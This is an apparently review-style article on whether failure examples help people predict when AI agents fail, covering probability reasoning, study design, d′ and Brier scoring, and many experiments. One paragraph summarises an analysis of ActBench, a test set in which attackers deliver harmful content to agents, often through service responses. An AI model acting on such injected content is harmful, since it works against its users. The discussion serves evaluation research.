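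Now the user sees a crash at a gap of 12 metres. That rules out a threshold of 10 and leaves 15, 20, 25 and 30. Three of those four are above 18, so the chance of a crash at 18 metres rises to 75 per cent.

This treats the 12-metre gap as if it had been fixed in advance and the user had then found out what happened. Suppose instead that somebody drew the example at random from all the gaps at which the car crashes. If the threshold were 30 metres, 60 per cent of those gaps would be longer than 12 metres, so an example as short as this one would be a little surprising. It would be less surprising with a threshold of 15. The probability of drawing any particular gap is proportional to one divided by the threshold, which gives the four remaining thresholds these weights:

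1/15 ≈ 0.067, 1/20 = 0.050, 1/25 = 0.040, 1/30 ≈ 0.033.

They add up to 0.190, and the three thresholds above 18 metres account for about 0.123 of that. The chance of a crash at 18 metres is therefore 0.123 / 0.190, or about 65 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps. It also shows the effect of adding a safe stop at 22 metres to the crash at 12 metres, with the crash treated as it was at first.

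| Present gap | No example | Crash at 12 m | Crash at 12 m, drawn at random from failing gaps | Crash at 12 m and safe stop at 22 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 m | 60% | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 23 m | 40% | 50% | 39% | 0% |
| 28 m | 20% | 25% | 18% | 0% |

The single crash at 12 metres changes the user's estimates little because the user already suspected that short gaps were dangerous. The table also shows that a gap's distance from 12 metres is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the car will crash. Gaps of 6 and 18 metres are equally far from 12, but the car is certain to crash at 6.

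A retrieval program returns the failure closest to the present state, so an example that looks like a warning can be evidence that the car will stop safely. Suppose the collection holds just two drives, with gaps of 12 and 17 metres, and the program returns the crash at 12 when the present gap is 18. If the car had crashed at 17, the program would have returned that crash instead. So the car must have stopped safely at 17, which means the threshold is 15 and the car will also stop safely at 18. A user who knows which gaps are in the collection can work this out, but other users can't tell whether the car stopped safely at the gaps in between or was never tested there.

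All of these figures also hold only if the user knows the gap is what matters. A user who blames the rain will consider a different region, such as "every wet road", and will wrongly expect a safe stop on a dry road with a gap of 12 metres. Good reasoning cannot correct that prediction, because the user is not considering the true failure region.

This mistake is easy to make with software agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a maps app, the page for setting up directions looks much like the page showing the route but does a different job. When a program grouped screens by appearance, the actions agents took within a group were only about 10 points more similar than actions in different groups. Grouping by function raised the difference to 24 points. People can probably learn to see function if somebody describes it to them. Five annotators who assessed 71 of these functional states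 agreed with one another 83.1 per cent of the time, but they did not have to predict any failures.

### Why it helps to add a success

A crash at 12 metres shows that the threshold is above 12, but puts no upper limit on it. The 30-metre limit in the example came from what the user already believed. If the user had considered every multiple of five from 10 to 60 metres, ten thresholds would still have been possible after the same crash. Nine of them are above 18, so the chance of a crash at 18 metres would have been 90 per cent instead of 75. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same failure and still disagree if they started with different beliefs about how bad the agent might be.

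A safe stop at 22 metres settles most of that disagreement. It rules out every threshold above 22, so only 15 and 20 remain whether the user's list went up to 30 or to 60, and the chance of a crash at 18 metres is 50 per cent. A failure alone sets only a lower limit on the threshold, and the safe stop adds an upper one.

How much the user learns from a success depends on which one they see. A safe stop at 35 metres would rule out none of the thresholds on the original list, while a safe stop at 16 would rule out all but 15. The success also has to resemble the failure in other ways. If the crash happened on a wet road and the safe stop on a dry one, the user cannot tell whether the gap or the road surface made the difference.

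The inference is also weaker when crashes depend partly on chance. Suppose the car crashes in only 80 per cent of drives below the threshold, and never above it. The safe stop at 22 metres might then have been luck, so it no longer rules out thresholds of 25 and 30 metres, though it makes them less likely. Adding the safe stop to the crash example still lowers the chance of a crash at 18 metres from 60 per cent to 47 per cent.

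Software testers have long looked for pairs like this, because programs often go wrong at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) asked 27 software professionals to rate explanations of 20 such pairs for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. In one pair, two email addresses differed by a single dot, which made one of them invalid. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations, but the professionals were not told this in the survey. Of their ratings, 63.5 per cent were positive and 17 per cent were negative.

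The six participants who were interviewed talked more about examples than about prose. They wanted to see the values on each side of the boundary and what the program should do with them. They also asked for more pairs close to the first, to see how the behaviour changed. Akbarova and colleagues therefore recommend including at least one more pair on either side. Some survey respondents complained about pairs in which the program behaved the same way on both sides, because those didn't seem to show a boundary.

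These simple programs convert dates or calculate body mass index, and unlike most agents, they normally give the same result when an input is repeated. Akbarova and colleagues also collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could predict what the programs would do with new inputs. Only such a test could settle one interviewee's worry that people who receive an explanation might concentrate on what it covers and stop drawing their own conclusions.

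### An example does not show the cause

A recording of a car crashing in the rain does not show whether the wet road caused the crash. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make this objection to much of the research on language-model agents, in which a person or another model reads the record of a finished run and names what went wrong. They argue that nobody can tell from the record alone whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They point to one well-known list of failure types, whose creators reported that agents often made verification errors in successful runs too.

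Pakhomov and Nijkamp, for example, analysed ActBench, an existing set of tests in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something unsafe. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks they examined, the harmful content reached the agent through a response from a service, but 84.6 per cent of all the test cases delivered it that way. About the same share of successful attacks would be expected even if the route made no difference. After allowing for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between services and other routes. A user who saw one of these successful attacks would very probably see harmful content arrive from a service, but this would not show that the agent was especially vulnerable to that route.

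Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to test such claims by running the agent again. The researcher restores the agent and its environment to a point partway through the episode, changes only the supposed cause of the failure, and lets the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp focus mainly on what the agent has already seen and done, so the researcher might correct an earlier error in that history or insert a new one. In the car example, the researcher would rerun the crash with the same gap and speed but on a dry road.

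If the car then stops, the water mattered in this case. If it still crashes, the water may still have contributed. In the simulated car scene that Yaacov and colleagues analysed, removing one obstacle did not prevent the crash because the others were enough to cause it.

Restarting an agent from exactly the same point can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried it in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored several copies of each. The copies of each state all agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 matched. A researcher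 who reran the crash on a dry road without restoring that position could therefore see the car avoid the crash by chance and wrongly credit the road surface. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, though, the final score was the same every time, so the practical harm is unclear.

Users can sometimes predict well without knowing the cause, but those who wrongly blame the rain will make a wrong prediction on the first dry day when the gap is short. A rerun on a dry road would correct them beforehand if the car crashed again. If it stopped, they would have a success that differs from the failure only in that the road was dry.

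## How do researchers measure whether people can predict failures?

A sound failure prediction test goes like this:

1. Show the participant the explanation, such as a video of the car crashing on a wet road from a gap of 12 metres.
2. Show a new state and hide the outcome. The gap is now 16 metres, say, and the road is dry.
3. Ask whether the agent will succeed or fail, and how likely a failure is, from 0 to 100 per cent.
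4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other states, then score the answers against what the agent did.

Participants should not see any outcomes until the end, because each one is another example to learn from. Researchers should also run the agent several times from each test state. If the car crashes in 70 per cent of runs from some state, a participant who knows this and answers "failure" will still be wrong in the other 30 per cent.

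Researchers have tested whether people can predict the failures of systems that answer questions about pictures, but studies of agents often test other predictions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists tests in which people predict an agent's next action, its overall goal, its next sub-goal, or what would have to change for it to act differently. None of these tests directly measures whether people can predict if the agent will succeed. For example, someone could correctly predict that a self-driving car will brake without knowing whether it will brake in time.

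### Which groups to compare

Researchers need comparison groups who take the same test after seeing something else, because most people already know that a short gap is dangerous and could score well without the example. Each participant should be in only one group, since an example they have already seen could affect their later answers.

| What the comparison group sees | What the comparison with a similar failure shows |
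|---|---|
| No example | Whether the example helps at all |
| A failure chosen at random | Whether it matters that the example is similar |
| A success from a similar state | Whether it matters that the agent failed |
| A similar failure and a similar success (a matched pair) | How much a success adds |

If people predict just as well after seeing a random failure as after seeing a similar one, then choosing a distance and retrieving the closest case did not help. The matched pair contains two episodes, so people who see it might do better simply because they saw more of the agent. Adding a group that sees two similar failures would control for this.

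Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, to show whether people are close to guessing or biased towards certain answers.

### Which states to test

Suppose the car crashes whenever the gap is below 20 metres, whether the road is wet or dry. After seeing it crash with a 12-metre gap on a wet road, one user correctly blames the gap and guesses the 20-metre limit. A second blames the rain, and a third concludes that the car always crashes.

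| Test state | What the car does | User who blames the gap | User who blames the rain | User who always expects a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m, wet | Crashes | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 16 m, dry | Crashes | Crash | Safe stop | Crash |
| 24 m, wet | Stops safely | Safe stop | Crash | Crash |
| 24 m, dry | Stops safely | Safe stop | Safe stop | Crash |
| Correct answers | | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three users would answer correctly if the test used only the first state. The dry road at 16 metres reveals the mistake about the rain, so test states have to differ from the example in more than one way. But the user who always expects a crash gets both 16-metre cases right and is wrong only on states outside the failure region. Repeating the example itself (12 metres in the wet) would only test whether users remember it.

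### Why accuracy misleads

In real use, most agents succeed more often than they fail, and then the share of correct answers is a poor measure. Take an agent that fails in 20 of 100 test cases. A user who answers "success" every time is right in 80 of them. A second user tries to tell the cases apart, with these results:

| | Agent fails (20 cases) | Agent succeeds (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User predicts failure | 12 | 16 |
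| User predicts success | 8 | 64 |

The second user is right in 76 cases, so their accuracy is lower than that of someone who ignores the cases altogether. But they give a warning in 60 per cent of the failures (the hit rate) and only 20 per cent of the successes (the false-alarm rate).

Accuracy also gives a missed crash and a needless warning equal weight. If the second user took over in all 28 cases where they predicted failure, they would prevent 12 crashes. That would be worthwhile if a crash is more than about 2.3 times (28 divided by 12) as bad as an interruption.

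In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), participants watched ten videos of an agent in a small world of four rooms, then predicted whether it would reach its goal from new starting points. Each group saw videos chosen in a different way. The groups' average accuracies ranged from 63 to 69 per cent and did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 75 per cent if every room came up equally often. The accuracies alone don't show whether participants could tell which room the agent could succeed from.

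### Separating discrimination from pessimism

Signal detection theory offers a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates how well people tell failures from successes from how ready they are to predict failure. The theory supposes that each case gives the user some impression of danger, and that the user predicts failure when this impression passes a personal threshold. Failures look more dangerous on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. In the basic version, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets it out, both sets follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The formula is

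d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the second user, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. A user who can't tell the cases apart has a d′ of 0.

Now suppose a frightening video only makes this user more pessimistic, lowering their threshold by half a standard deviation. Their hit rate rises from 60 to 77 per cent and their false-alarm rate from 20 to 37 per cent, but d′ is still 1.1 because the user is no better or worse at telling the cases apart. A researcher who counted only the failures the user caught would conclude that the video helped, while one who looked at accuracy would see a fall from 76 to 66 per cent. Showing people a random failure might well have this effect, so researchers should compare d′ across the groups.

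The formula does not work when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, the user who always answers "success" has a hit rate of 0.5/21, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/81 and a d′ of about 0.5. Their d′ should be 0, because they made no attempt to tell the cases apart, and it would be 0 if there were 50 failures and 50 successes.

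Including equal numbers of successes and failures also helps when a test is short. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, a ten-question test has only two failures, so a person's hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

Researchers can balance the test because each rate is calculated from only one kind of case, so d′ does not depend directly on the mix of cases. *Represented but misread* (2026) checked this with language models that judged whether AI had written each text. The prompt stated that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written, which should change how readily a model answers "AI" but not how well it tells the texts apart. Researchers could run the same check on people by telling them different failure rates.

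The mix of failures and successes still affects how often a warning is right, which matters to anyone acting on it. With 20 failures in 100 cases, 12 of the second user's 28 warnings are right, or 43 per cent. If the agent failed in only 1 per cent of cases, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would produce about 2,040 warnings in 10,000 cases, and only 60 of them, or 3 per cent, would be right. An example can therefore look more useful in a balanced test than it would be with an agent that rarely fails.

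### Scoring stated probabilities

A user deciding whether to take over from an agent needs to know how likely it is to fail, which a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show. The Brier score measures the accuracy of stated probabilities. The score for one case is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of failure and o is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. Researchers average this over all cases, and a lower score is better.

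| What the user states, with 20 failures in 100 cases | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.20 |
| 20% every time | 0.16 |
| 100% for the second user's 28 warnings, 0% for the rest | 0.24 |
| 43% for the same 28 warnings, 11% for the rest | 0.14 |

The last two rows describe the same ability to tell cases apart, but they differ in how closely the predictions match the agent's actual failure rates, which were 43 per cent for cases with a warning and 11 per cent for the others. Someone who learns from an example which cases are riskier, but becomes far too confident, can score worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

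People can expect their best Brier score when they report how confident they actually are, but this is not true of every score that uses confidence. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) used a different score in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They converted participants' confidence into a number from 0.2 to 1, then added it for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. A participant who knew this rule would do best to exaggerate, because someone who is 60 per cent sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by claiming a confidence of 1 but only 0.12 by claiming 0.6.

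### Why not just ask people whether it helped?

Tambwekar and Gombolay tested whether the explanations people like also help them predict. Their 231 participants first watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a motorway, which ended with the car crossing a finish line or crashing. They then watched four short clips and, for each, chose from five options what the car would do next. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with an explanation of the car's policy, which was a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or program code.

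People predicted best with the decision tree. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's statistical model, the tree led to about 1.3 more correct answers out of four than the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than the ordinary text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The tree's advantage over text was smaller for people with less experience of computer science.

The crash video comes close to a failure example, although Tambwekar and Gombolay did not match it to the test clips. Participants who saw the car crash had a worse attitude to the agent than those who saw it finish, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Participants may still have learned something from the crash. The main score was the improvement between the two rounds of questions, and participants had seen the video before both, so anything they learned from it would largely cancel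 out.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps people predict an AI's output. They showed 200 participants jagged line graphs and asked whether an AI would label each one A or B. The AI was simulated, and its label depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. A coloured highlight was supposed to mark that stretch. Four groups saw highlights that overlapped the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 and 55 per cent respectively. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50 per cent, which makes accuracy a fair measure.

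| Overlap | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% overlap, in points (95% confidence interval) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | −0.31 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 |

The result for 85 per cent is inconclusive because the interval includes both no effect and a large one. The drop from 70 to 55 per cent made little further difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out an additional loss of 10 points or more.

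Even fully correct highlights helped only some participants, which the averages don't show. With these highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights mostly reduced the number of people who were helped.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, who did barely better than chance, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the group with correct highlights. Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well with correct highlights could describe the AI's rule, though some of the others may have known it and been unable to put it into words.

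A failure example could mislead people in a similar way if the program that retrieved it used the wrong features, though this experiment involved neither an agent nor failures. Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't say whether the badly placed highlights were useless or drew people away from the right part of the graph. They calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. At that group size, comparing a similar failure with the four alternatives above would take 250 people.

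### Using language models in place of people

Human participants are expensive, so some researchers give the prediction test to a language model instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can do well on the test without using the explanation. The models had to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, such as film reviews or short biographies. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier labelled half correctly and half incorrectly, which meant that a model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent.

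On several sets of texts, models scored above 70 per cent when they had only the task description and the names of the labels, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its decisions. Explanations added little for three of the four models and did not clearly improve the fourth's score. In one comparison, one explanation method listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label "dentist", while another listed "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The models' average score was 71.2 per cent with either method.

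Replacing the label names with terms like "Class 1" stopped the models from solving the task directly, but it meant an explanation could help just by revealing the real labels. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only showed which label each term stood for. It beat all the genuine methods of the same type, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

A test of failure examples could also give away the answers. If the program shows an example only when the agent's current state is close to a recorded failure, seeing one suggests that the agent will fail, whatever the example shows. Researchers could control for this by showing the comparison group a random failure in the same cases.

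Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the system's errors, adding a dummy explanation that leaks the answer, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models can't easily solve on their own. They tested only fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. Even if a language model scored well, that would not show that a person could learn the same thing from a video of a crash.

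### Scoring explanations by the bugs they help fix

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose leaving prediction out altogether. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. The repair score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

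where P_post is the agent's performance after the repair, P_broken its performance with the fault, and P_clean its performance if it had never had the fault. If a broken agent scores 40 points, a sound one 90 and the repaired one 75, the repair score is 35/50 = 0.7. The main version of the score counts anything below 0 as 0, so Rachum and colleagues will also report the uncut figure to catch repairs that made the agent worse.

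Rachum and colleagues also plan two comparison groups. In one, a coding model gets no explanation method, and they will subtract its score from the others to measure what each method adds. In the other, the model gets a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough idea of the best result to expect. They predict that for some fault, at least one method will do worse than no method because it points to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

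The benchmark has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, and they suggest checking whether it does through interviews with about 12 people who know software engineering.

Repairing an agent is also closer to diagnosis than to failure prediction. A coding model might fix the car's late braking by retraining it, without being able to predict the gaps at which the old version would have crashed.

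## Does seeing an agent's behaviour or failures help people predict what it will do?

No known experiment has shown people exactly one failure and then asked them to predict whether the agent will fail in a new but similar state. Such work is scattered across robotics, machine learning and interface design, so one may have gone unnoticed. The studies that show people one failure at a time don't ask for predictions, and those that do ask show several episodes or a summary of many.

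In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, for instance, each participant read one short scenario for each of five types of agent failure. After each scenario, they said how serious the failure would be, how easily they would notice it, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Willingness to delegate depends on how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it seems, so it is not a prediction of whether the agent will fail.

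### People who have seen only successes

Frost and colleagues found that people predicted success or failure about equally well whichever videos of the four-room agent they had watched. In a second task in the same experiment, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten videos, saw the agent in the unfamiliar room, and chose which of three clips showed what it did next. One wrong clip showed a different agent reaching the goal, and the other showed a different agent failing in another way.

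One of three groups watched randomly chosen runs from the familiar room. The second watched runs from the same room that contained the moments when the agent was most certain of its next action. The third watched what the agent did after a separate program had steered it to a random place it could reach and handed back control. Frost and colleagues call this third set of runs counterfactual trajectories. Only these included runs from the room used in the test.

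| Videos | Chose the right clip (guessing: 33%) | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Runs with the agent's surest moments | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

The counterfactual group chose the right clip significantly more often than the others, but barely more often than if they had guessed. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the group that was right only 4 per cent of the time must have strongly preferred a wrong clip. It was probably the one in which the agent reached the goal, because they had repeatedly watched the agent succeed. Frost and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, but they did notice participants assuming that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Seeing the agent in the right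 room seems to have stopped people from assuming this, but not to have taught them how the agent would behave there.

None of the groups saw videos chosen because the agent failed, so the study can't show what seeing failures adds. The success-or-failure task came close to testing this by accident. One agent could succeed only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right. The random runs for both agents came from the top-left room, so they would mostly have shown successes for the first agent and failures for the second. Frost and colleagues report only a combined accuracy for both agents, so we can't tell whether people predicted one better than the other.

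Even a breakdown of the scores would need careful interpretation. Each agent failed when starting from three of the four rooms, so people who assumed that it did the same thing everywhere would probably score much better after watching failures than after watching successes, even though their reasoning was equally poor in both cases.

In a second study, people who had no relevant information also did much worse than chance. Mountain Car is a simulation in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, showed 33 people a still from it and asked what the agent would do next. Only one answered correctly, although the car has three possible actions.

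An example has the most to offer in cases like these, where people's expectations are confidently wrong.

### People who made a robot fail themselves

The best evidence that seeing failures helps people predict them comes from Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*. An experimenter moved a small robot through a table-top model of a hospital while each participant watched the robot's simulated laser readings on a tablet. The laser measures the distance to the walls, and the robot finds its position by comparing those distances with a map. Two corridors of the same shape give identical readings, so the robot can't determine which one it is in.

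Participants saw this happen, then worked through other ways to make the robot fail. They placed it where too few cameras could see it, and watched it approach things a laser can miss, such as a glass door or a table with thin legs. Each exercise included a short explanation of the cause of the failure.

Before and after the session, participants took a test that Balali and colleagues call Predict, Reason, Fix. They looked at pictures of several scenes, picked those in which the robot might fail, and then chose the reason and the best fix. Another group used a website with videos in place of the hands-on parts. The sessions improved people's understanding of navigation failures, and the hands-on version worked better than the website. Balali and colleagues suspect this is partly because an experimenter in the room made people pay attention.

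By contrast, participants had little to learn from a parallel exercise on object detection, because they were already good at spotting the failures before the session. They tried to stop a camera from recognising a wet-floor sign by moving the camera too far away or to an odd angle, changing the light, blocking the view or adding clutter. Scores in the website group fell, perhaps because participants were bored or tired.

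The navigation result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one failure would be enough, because participants saw many failures, with reasons, in a session of about 43 minutes. No group received the reasons without the failures, so the reasons may account for most of the effect. The navigation survey also had only 11 questions, based on three scenarios. Participants who had to pick "one or more" scenes knew that at least one was a failure, which a user deciding whether to trust a robot would not know.

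### Showing how often the agent fails in states like this one

Users can't tell from a single failure how likely the next one is. Liu and colleagues' method, CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), shows this likelihood in a diagram. It groups similar states from up to 500 recorded steps of an agent's behaviour and draws each group as a node, with a description in words and arrows for the agent's likely actions. Each node also has a failure probability, which is how likely the agent is to fail if it starts there.

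Liu and colleagues tested the CAPS diagram on 163 online workers, 33 of whom saw no diagram. The others saw either a CAPS diagram or one made by an older method. They first matched a still from Mountain Car to a node in the diagram. Then they learned which node was right and predicted what the agent would do next.

| What people saw | Number of people | Named the next action correctly |
|---|---|---|
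| No diagram | 33 | 3% |
| Topin and Veloso's diagram | 39 | 28% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' diagram | 45 | 47% |
| CAPS diagram | 46 | 87% |

The older diagrams had no text descriptions, which may explain much of the gap. The task also mostly involved reading a diagram, since the arrows out of each node are labelled with the agent's actions.

Students in a second study had an even easier task. They looked at a CAPS diagram and said how likely the agent was to fail from the start, a number that was printed on the diagram. About 94 per cent of 51 answers were correct for a simple grid world, and about 98 per cent of 44 for Mountain Car. There was no comparison group. The study shows that people can find a stated probability, but it did not test whether they would use it well when deciding whether to rely on the agent.

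The students' confidence in their understanding rose in 15 of the 51 grid-world cases and fell in 10. It rose in 21 of the 44 Mountain Car cases and fell in 8. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that 68.2 per cent of users became more confident, which matches neither result.

A stated probability spares users from generalising from one case, but its accuracy depends on how the program groups the states. Suppose one node covers equal numbers of approaches on wet and dry roads, and the car crashes in 30 per cent of the wet ones and none of the dry ones. The node will give a crash probability of 15 per cent, which is half the true risk on a wet road and too high on a dry one. A failure example has the same weakness when it is judged similar by a measure that ignores rain, but the user can at least see in the video that the road is wet.

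*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a display that is closer to a failure example. The agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along lines on a board while avoiding enemies. It played well only when the game was almost identical to the one it had trained on. Removing a single enemy made it noticeably worse, although it had seemed to use clever tactics such as hiding until enemies had passed.

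The display changed the current state in several ways and showed how well the agent would do in each altered version. It could add a line to the board, mark a line as already filled in, or move the player. A green border meant that the agent would score more than 75 per cent of its usual average, and a red border meant less. A red border therefore indicated a failure in a state very similar to the current one, although the user did not see the failed episode.

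The display also showed a written commentary and a graph of two measures next to these scenarios. The first measure was the distance between the current state and the nearest state from the agent's training, using the agent's own network to represent both. The second was the error in the agent's estimate of its future score. Calculating that error required playing each game to the end, so people could not have used this version of the display as a warning during play.

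Eighteen people, some of whom had the display, watched three agents. They filled in questionnaires, then looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each agent would do. The group with the display predicted only slightly better, which the researchers called inconclusive.

The results do not support the significant rise in trust reported in the abstract. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with the display and 2.6 without it (p = .058). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12. Acceptance of the system was significantly higher with the display, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. However, people with the display also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five.

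A good explanation might well have lowered trust rather than raised it, because an agent that fails when one enemy disappears deserves less trust than its usual play suggests.

### An example from the same situation or a more revealing one

A failure example comes from a situation like the present one because such examples are assumed to be the most useful. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested a version of that assumption, though with a different kind of judgement. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid. Some balls earned points, others lost them points, and stepping in lava lost them more. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program replaced it with the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections. The replacement could be better or worse, and in most groups the participant decided whether to keep it. Each participant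 went through this process five times.

The 280 people in the analysis were in four groups:

- 62 saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 saw them on a random board.
- 73 saw them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.
- 69 saw no demonstration and got the new agent automatically.

Solomon and colleagues scored each choice on whether the chosen agent was better on the board the participant had corrected, and on whether it was better on average across 18 boards. The most useful comparison is between the people who saw the same board and those who saw the salient contrast.

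| | Saw the same board | Saw the salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the corrected board, when the update had helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Right across the 18 boards, when the update had done harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board accepted more than half of the harmful updates, which is worse than chance. An update can improve play on one board and harm it on most others, and people who see only the improvement have no reason to reject the update. A salient contrast showed the harm more often.

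The same-board group did best at judging the corrected board itself, but its lead over the group with no demonstration was not statistically significant (p = .088). Because 74 per cent of the automatic updates helped on that board, a person who accepted all of them would usually have been right. The size of the reported test statistics also implies that Solomon and colleagues counted each choice as a separate observation, although one person made several, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

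Participants did not notice that some demonstrations helped less than others. They rated all three kinds about equally satisfying, and the same-board group gave the highest ratings for how well they could see what their corrections had changed in the agent. At the end, each person chose whether they or their agent would play a round for a bonus. Those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't, but only in the salient-contrast group.

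This suggests that failure examples should be matched to the decision a person is making. A driver who wants to know whether the car will stop now is asking about one state, so a clip of a crash from a similar state is relevant. The same clip could badly mislead a driver who is deciding whether to use the car all winter. However, Solomon and colleagues' participants compared two agents and did not have to say whether either would fail.

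Menkes and colleagues chose examples by a different rule, for people who had to decide when to take over from a simulated car. They scored a set of five episodes by how well a computer model could learn the agent's policy from those episodes alone. The model then estimated how likely the agent was to take each action in other episodes, and the score was

score = the average of log P(a | s),

where s is a state in those other episodes, a is the action the agent took there, and P(a | s) is the probability the model gave it. If the model always gives the true action a probability of 0.9, the score is about −0.11. At 0.5 it is about −0.69, so a higher score means a better imitation. There are too many possible sets of five to check them all, so Menkes and colleagues used a search that repeatedly mixed episodes from the best sets it had found.

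People who saw a high-scoring set made better decisions about when to take over from the car than people who saw a low-scoring set (p = .02). This result counts only five of the ten questions they were asked, because the other five had no right answer. The car drove badly in the leftmost lane, where it did only one thing, either accelerating or slowing down.

A model can't learn to imitate left-lane driving from episodes that contain none, so the high-scoring sets probably showed more of it. If so, people may have done better simply because they had seen the agent drive in the relevant lane. Everyone saw some episodes, so the study can't show how well people would have chosen without seeing any.

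An episode can satisfy this rule without ending in failure. Collisions distracted people in the pilot study, so they might learn more from a clip of the agent driving badly without crashing. Researchers could test this by stopping the video just before the impact and describing the outcome in words.

### Mistakes that the robot would never make

Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used examples of people's errors, so it isn't a direct test of whether an agent's failures help people predict what it will do. It taught participants how two simulated robots choose their routes. One, a taxi, delivers a package and avoids mud when the detour is short enough. The other moves more efficiently once it has picked up a skateboard. Both robots always followed the best route. Narayan took the most common wrong answers from people in earlier studies, such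 as sending the taxi through the mud, and presented them as routes for participants to correct.

All 39 participants watched correct demonstrations, answered practice questions and saw the right route whenever they made a mistake. In the practice questions, 14 participants only predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained their answer in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Everyone then predicted routes in new layouts, and 30 people came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

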